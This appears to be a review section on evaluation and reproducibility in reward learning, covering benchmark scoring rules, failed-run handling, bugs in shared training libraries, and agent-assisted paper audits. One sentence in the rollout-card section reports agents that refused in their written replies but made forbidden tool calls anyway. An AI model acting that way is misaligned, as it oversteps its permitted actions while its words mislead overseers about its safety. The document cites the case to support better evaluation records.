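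AlpacaEval 2, the chat benchmark on which SimPO beat DPO, corrects win rates for answer length with a statistical model. The model predicts the judge's choice from which system wrote the answer, how much longer it is than the reference answer, and how hard the prompt is. The code then sets the difference in length to zero and recomputes the win rate. Suppose a system wins 60% of comparisons, which corresponds to log-odds of 0.41, and its extra length accounts for 0.30 of that. Ignoring differences between prompts, the remaining 0.11 gives a length-controlled win rate of about 53%.

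This correction can't distinguish useful length from padding. It also doesn't adjust for other superficial features, such as the bullet points in the example from *R-Align*, or for variation between training runs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* trained SimPO with five seeds, and the AlpacaEval 2 scores had a standard deviation of 3.6 points. SimPO's published leads over DPO on this benchmark were between 3.8 and 6.4 points. The two sets of results used different models and data, so the comparison is rough, but confirming leads of that size takes several runs per method.

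### The same model under two evaluation programs

The remaining evidence is about language models and agents in general, not reward learning. It is relevant because reward learning researchers use many of the same benchmarks and evaluation programs to test the policies they train.

Masters and colleagues recount a well-known case from 2023 involving MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. LLaMA-65B, an early open model from Meta, scored 63.7 with the evaluation code from Berkeley and 48.8, with identical weights, with another program, lm-evaluation-harness. The programs used different prompt templates and extracted the answer in different ways. For example, a program can compare the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D, or to the full text of the four answers. The gap was 12.6 points for the smaller LLaMA-30B and 10.5 for another model, Falcon-40B. A ranking that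 mixed scores from the two programs could easily have put a weaker model first.

Neither program published the prompts, outputs and grading inputs, so outsiders had to run the model again to find out what one program's score would be under the other's rules.

### What happens to failed runs?

In 2026 Masters and colleagues examined the code of 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating models, including TRL, verl and OpenRLHF. They looked at what each does when something goes wrong, for instance when a model's answer is unreadable or a server fails. None of the 50 showed the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. Nine recorded failures somewhere else, 31 dropped them without a visible count, and 11 could silently change the headline number. (The figures add up to 51 because one repository has two scoring paths that behave differently.)

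One of the 11 is FastChat, which runs the chatbot test MT-Bench. A language model judge rates each answer, and the code searches its reply for the rating. If the code can't find one, it records −1 and later leaves the answer out of the average. Suppose the judge rates 70 answers at an average of 8 and gives unreadable replies for another 10. The reported score is 8 regardless of how good those 10 answers were. If this happens more often for one model than for another, it could change their ranking, and readers couldn't tell from the headline scores.

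OpenAI's simple-evals has a similar problem with SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. It counts unreadable responses as "not attempted" and reports accuracy only on attempted questions. If a model gave 30 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 60 unreadable ones, it would score 75% despite answering only 30% of the questions correctly.

The audit shows what the code would do with a failure, not how often failures occur, and dropping failures does no harm in a run that has none. The 50 repositories also aren't a random sample. Only 15 are reinforcement learning frameworks, and the rest are mainly benchmarks and evaluation programs, many for agents that write software, browse the web or use other tools. The audit is therefore a good reason to ask for failure counts in reward learning papers, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many of those papers' results would change.

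### Scoring the same outputs again

To measure the effect of scoring rules directly, Masters and colleagues took published outputs and scored them in more than one way:

| Benchmark | What changed | Largest difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | code that runs the tests or extracts answers | 0.6 points |
| GPQA (science questions) | code that runs the tests or extracts answers | 1.0 |
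| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | whether a missing answer counts as a failure | 2.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | fixed rules or a language model as judge | 4.2 |
| τ-bench (customer service with tools) | checking the final database or the list of actions | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | what counts as a pass | 20.9 |

The largest difference is in MLE-Bench, where 34.2% of submissions beat the median human competitor and 13.3% would have won a gold medal. It is also the least surprising, because the two figures measure different things, and a paper that states its definition won't mislead anyone. In τ-bench, changing the scoring rule reversed the order of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is more worrying because both rules are meant to measure whether the agent did its job.

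For simple tasks with short answers, the choice of program made little difference in these tests. The LLaMA-65B case shows that the choice can matter, but the prompts also differed there, so the model produced new outputs for each program.

Masters and colleagues also list 37 cases in which two codebases or conventions led to different reported values. The list is less convincing than the scoring experiment, because only five of the cases compare the same output under two rules. One case is a 15.6-point gap between two software agents, SWE-agent and Agentless, on SWE-bench Verified. When they rescored the published submissions, the treatment of missing answers explained only 2.3 of those points. Another case is a difference in software speed rather than in reporting, with OpenRLHF finishing a round of GRPO training in 1,657 seconds and TRL in 5,189.

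### Publishing the rollouts

Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish a "rollout card" with their results. The card records every rollout, including the task, the model's actions, any tool responses, the timing and any failures. It also gives the exact version of each scoring rule and lists what that rule left out. Anyone could then apply another rule to the same rollouts without running the model again.

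They demonstrated the benefit with existing public records. For example, one benchmark tested whether agents refuse harmful requests in their written replies. Of the 4,855 replies it scored as safe, 1,002 came from agents that made a forbidden tool call anyway. The published files already contained both labels, so finding this required no new runs.

Storage needs vary greatly. Records from a system of several cooperating agents take up about 4 MB per run, or 4.25 GB for 1,056 runs. A τ-bench run takes up about 91 KB, and a single multiple-choice answer takes up 2 to 5 KB. At 2 to 5 KB each, the million PPO episodes in Huang and colleagues' reproduction would fit into about 2 to 5 GB, so storing them would take few resources compared with training. Researchers also have to convert their logs to the format and remove private or licensed material. Masters and colleagues released software for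 the conversion but don't report how long it takes. They acknowledge that researchers who publish a rollout card can still choose the most flattering measure.

With saved responses, other reward learning researchers could apply a different judge, control for length in another way or count the unreadable ratings. But Malik and colleagues had to train a policy with a highly ranked reward model to find out that it makes a poor training signal. Saved responses would not have shown this in advance.

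## Do shared libraries correct errors or spread them?

Shared libraries do both, because corrections and new bugs reach everyone who updates. In the best-documented recent case, bugs in shared training code weakened the baselines in several papers, so the papers' new methods looked better than they were.

### The arguments for and against

A researcher who needs PPO or GAIL only as a baseline has little reason to test it as thoroughly as a library's maintainers do. A library also has many users who might notice a bug, and its maintainers only have to fix it in one place. They can also add safeguards. The *imitation* library, for example, rejects tasks whose episodes vary in length. Methods that share code, as GAIL and AIRL do in that library, are also easier to compare fairly.

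A shared library can also spread errors, because one bug can affect every paper that used it. Researchers easily mistake the library's default settings for the algorithm itself. Agreement between papers is weaker evidence when they share code. Suppose five groups find that a new method beats a baseline, and all five ran the baseline with the same library. If the library's version is broken, all five comparisons have the same flaw. Running more seeds wouldn't help, because every run would have the bug.

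The harm a bug does depends on which methods use the broken code. If the new method and the baseline both use it, the damage may partly cancel out when they are compared, but if only the baseline uses it, the new method looks better by the full amount of the damage.

### An averaging error known since 2021

Large batches often don't fit in a GPU's memory. Gradient accumulation gets around this by splitting a batch into smaller ones, adding up their gradients and then updating the model once. The result should be the same as with the full batch, apart from rounding. In Hugging Face's trainer it wasn't, because the code averaged the loss within each small batch and then averaged those averages. Here is an example with two small batches:

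| | Tokens | Average loss per token | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| Batch 2 | 90 | 1.0 | 90 |

The average over all tokens is 110 / 100 = 1.1, but averaging the two batch means gives (2.0 + 1.0) / 2 = 1.5, because each token in the small batch then counts nine times as much as one in the large batch. As with GRPO's division by length, the error is harmless in pretraining, where batches usually have equal token counts. Fine-tuning examples vary in length, so the error affects almost every fine-tuning step.

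Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024) credits someone named Zhaofeng with finding the error in 2021 and Benjamin Marie with rediscovering it in October 2024. Unsloth's developers, Daniel and Michael Han, then trained with an effective batch size of 16, split in several ways, and saw a higher loss with more splits. Higher precision didn't help, although some people had blamed rounding. When the Hans removed the division by token count, all the loss curves matched, so the division was the cause. Their proof that the faulty loss is always higher assumes that every sequence has the same total loss. If the short batch above had an average loss of 1.0 and the long one 2.0, the faulty figure would be 1.5, lower than the correct 1.9.

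The Hans published their fix on October 15, 2024, and two days later they reported that they had worked with Hugging Face to correct its trainers. The correction took days once the maintainers acted, but they acted about three years after the error was first discovered, even though the code was public and had many users.

The correction also didn't reach code outside Hugging Face's trainers. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports that verl fixed the same error in November 2025, while OpenRLHF and another popular tool, Llama-Factory, still had it in spring 2026. The error can also return in Hugging Face's trainer when users write their own loss function. According to the *Transformers documentation*, they should include the token count in that function, because otherwise the trainer doesn't divide by it.

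### Bugs that made new methods look better

Limozin and colleagues studied "mixed-policy" methods for teaching models to reason. The standard approach is supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. Mixed-policy methods combine the two, and several papers reported that they worked better.

Many of those papers had trained their fine-tuning baselines with OpenRLHF or Llama-Factory, or had copied the baseline scores from a paper that did. Both tools can use DeepSpeed, a library that can save GPU memory by keeping the optimiser on the CPU. In September 2024 a change to DeepSpeed introduced a bug in this option. When a batch was split up, only the gradients from the first part reached the optimiser. If a batch was split into eight parts, the model learned from only an eighth of the data, and no error message appeared. The bug could also affect TRL users who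 chose the same option.

To measure the damage, Limozin and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B Qwen model with OpenRLHF, fixing one bug at a time, and compared the results with verl, which doesn't use DeepSpeed. These are averages over six benchmarks and three seeds:

| Code | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| OpenRLHF, averaging error fixed | 49.1 |
| OpenRLHF, optimiser bug fixed | 53.4 |
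| OpenRLHF, both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

The optimiser bug lowered scores by about 5 points. The averaging error lowered them by less than 1 point, which is close to the variation between seeds. The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, so the optimiser bug affected only the baselines.

With the bugs fixed, the standard recipe averaged 57.0 on six maths benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the best published mixed-policy result. With an 8B Llama model, the scores were 43.7 and 21.5, respectively. On three benchmarks outside maths, the mixed-policy method SRFT still scored higher, with 62.5 against 59.9 for the standard recipe.

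Some of this evidence is limited. Limozin and colleagues took most of the rival methods' scores from the original papers, and they retrained two methods with one seed each. For two of the five methods, they couldn't confirm which code or settings had produced the baseline. They also didn't test whether a mixed-policy stage would help after correct fine-tuning. But their main finding, that the fine-tuning baselines were too weak, doesn't depend on these points.

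These experiments used checkable maths answers rather than human preferences, but RLHF also starts with supervised fine-tuning, and people do it with the same libraries. The Allen Institute ran into the averaging error while developing its chat models. According to *Tulu 3*, the institute's fine-tuned models were worse than models trained in other settings, such as on Google's TPU chips, and the error explained most of the gap. The institute switched from averaging the loss to summing it, and then had to find a new learning rate.

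In both cases, people noticed the problem because models trained with different code didn't match. Comparing runs within a single library would not have revealed it. Differential testing of reinforcement learning libraries relies on the same principle.

### Does releasing code make a paper reproducible?

If shared code can hide errors, it matters what makes a result reproducible without it. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, looked for what set the successes apart among 255 attempts to implement a paper without the authors' code. An attempt usually counted as a success if the new code confirmed at least 75% of the paper's claims. These are some of the 26 features that Raff tested:

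| Feature | Link with success | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of readings needed to implement the method | fewer is better | about 10⁻²⁴ |
| Authors answered questions (Raff contacted those of 50 papers) | positive | 0.00000006 |
| Paper gives hyperparameters | positive | 0.000008 |
| Equations per page | negative | 0.004 |
| Tables per page | positive | 0.010 |
| Authors released code | none found | 0.21 |
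| Paper names its hardware | none found | 0.26 |
| Year of publication | none found | 0.96 |

With 26 tests, one or two p-values would fall below 0.05 by chance, so the results for equations and tables are only suggestive. The strongest predictor is partly circular, because a paper that is hard to implement will need more readings. The study also reflects one person's skills and interests, and many of the papers described well-known methods that Raff wanted for a software library. Raff never reproduced a paper that needed a computing cluster, which is discouraging for research on large language models.

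Raff's finding of no link with code release suggests that authors who share code don't describe their methods any better than others. It doesn't show that code is useless, because Raff deliberately didn't use it. Using the code seems to help a lot. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which Gundersen and colleagues reproduced six of seven papers with shared code and data, but only five of 15 with shared data alone. With so few papers, this difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06 by Fisher's exact test).

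Shared code also has to run. Coakley and colleagues cite an older study by Collberg and Proebsting, who could run the code from only 48.3% of 601 computer science papers that had shared it. The failures include all causes, not just abandoned libraries, and the study wasn't specific to machine learning. In reward learning, the evidence on expired dependencies is limited to individual cases, such as the GAIL code that needs Theano and the OpenAI code that needs TensorFlow 1.

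### Can AI agents do the checking?

Reproducing a paper by hand can take months, so researchers have started giving the job to AI agents. Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, tested four agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Each agent had one attempt to reproduce a chosen result from each paper, using whatever the authors had released:

| Released by the authors | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
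|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing budget on average, so most agents gave up early. The most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The four models were not the strongest available in 2026, so stronger ones would probably do better. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, are more optimistic about agents replicating papers in that field. For now, an agent's failure to reproduce a paper is weak evidence against the paper.

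A much larger effort supports the same conclusion. In a 19-day event, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from ICML 2026. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, the automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or disputed claim in 23%. Teams got conflicting results on 242 papers. Authors confirmed some of the errors, including one where padding tokens had distorted an evaluation, but the organisers withdrew one accusation because the reproduction had compared running times in different units.

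Agents seem better at finding problems by reading code. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an agent compare papers with their code. It reported 609 discrepancies in 87 papers. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these and judged 1.7% to be wrong and another 8.3% trivial. The agent's reports are therefore usually correct, but this check doesn't show how many problems it missed. *ReproRepo* (2026) tests that using problems users had reported on GitHub. Without running any code, an agent predicted at least one related problem for 93.3% of the NeurIPS 2024 papers. One match per paper is a lenient standard, because the benchmark averages more than six problems per paper. The agents also struggled to say exactly where the problems were.

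Authors can prevent false alarms by stating what their code can reproduce. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) had agents check 133 tables and figures from 36 papers whose authors had already provided this information. Of the 85 checks that failed, 68 needed no action from the papers' authors, for instance because private data or a very long experiment made full reproduction impossible. Three of the 48 successful checks needed a clarification or repair. In all, human reviewers approved 20 requests to authors, and all 20 were eventually closed, although some results remained only partly checked.

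### What did conference checklists change?

In 2019 NeurIPS began requiring a reproducibility checklist and expecting, but not requiring, code with accepted papers that present a new algorithm. Pineau and colleagues report that the share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to about 74% in 2019. The checklist's effect is unclear because both measures began together and the share might have risen anyway. 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful.

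Coakley and colleagues used a language model to record seven kinds of documentation in 56,800 papers from five conferences, then compared the yearly trends before and after each conference introduced a checklist or similar guideline. The trend became steeper in 15 of 35 cases, no more than expected by chance. At NeurIPS, the share of papers with open code grew by 5.0 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.9 after it.

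This test could easily miss a real effect. ICML had only two years of data after its checklist, and a trend has to flatten as it approaches 100%. Reporting of hardware, however, grew faster at all five conferences, with growth at NeurIPS rising from 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points a year. Reporting of the experimental setup sped up only at NeurIPS. Checklists probably get authors to report things that take one sentence to add, but hardware was one of the features that didn't predict success in Raff's study.

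A "yes" on a checklist can also hide missing code. Of the 100 papers that Iversen and colleagues sampled, 87 had released code, but the agent found code for every result it traced in only 8% of the papers. NeurIPS has since tried another incentive. Its reproducibility challenge became an official conference track in 2026, according to *MLRC 2026*, so researchers can get credit for testing other people's claims.

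### Which checks are worth the cost?

Five checks have good support, and researchers can do them in roughly this order.

Matching the original result before changing the code is worthwhile because it catches a faulty installation, the wrong data or a misread setting. Agents in RECLAIM skipped this step more often than any other. It usually takes a few baseline runs, though old code can require old hardware. It can't catch a bug in the code that produced the original result. A team that matched the faulty OpenRLHF baseline would have got about 48 points and continued without noticing the bug.

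The baseline should get as much tuning as the new method. The SRFT paper trained its fine-tuning baseline with a learning rate one-tenth of what the other papers used. When Limozin and colleagues repeated that baseline, it scored 48.3. With the other papers' settings it scored 53.8, which cut SRFT's lead from 7.6 points to 2.1. Testing 12 settings with three seeds each takes 36 runs per method. A compromise that takes fewer runs is to try each setting once and repeat only the best one with several new seeds.

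Researchers should pin, or fix, the exact version of every package an experiment uses, including the simulator and the generation engine. This prevents an update from changing the algorithm halfway through a project, as TRL could have done when it changed its default averaging in August 2025. Pinning takes minutes, but it also preserves bugs. Anyone who pinned Hugging Face's trainer before October 2024 kept the averaging error. After an upgrade, researchers therefore need to rerun both the baseline and the new method.

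Repeating the key comparison in a second codebase is the best way to catch a bug in a shared library, and it is how Limozin and colleagues found theirs. If another library already has the baseline, this may take only a few runs. Writing new code can take months, as it did for Matthew Rahtz, so it makes sense to repeat only the comparison that the paper's main claim depends on. The check is most reliable when the two codebases have as little in common as possible. OpenRLHF, Llama-Factory and early versions of verl all had the averaging error, so their results could have agreed and still been wrong.

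Publishing configurations and raw outputs lets other people find mistakes that the authors missed. One of the mixed-policy papers, on a method called ReLIFT, didn't release its fine-tuning configuration, so outsiders still can't tell for certain whether the DeepSpeed bug affected its baseline. Raw results also expose faults that can't be seen in an average, such as the sampler bug that made runs with different seeds identical. Sharing a configuration file takes almost no effort, though full rollout records need more storage and preparation.
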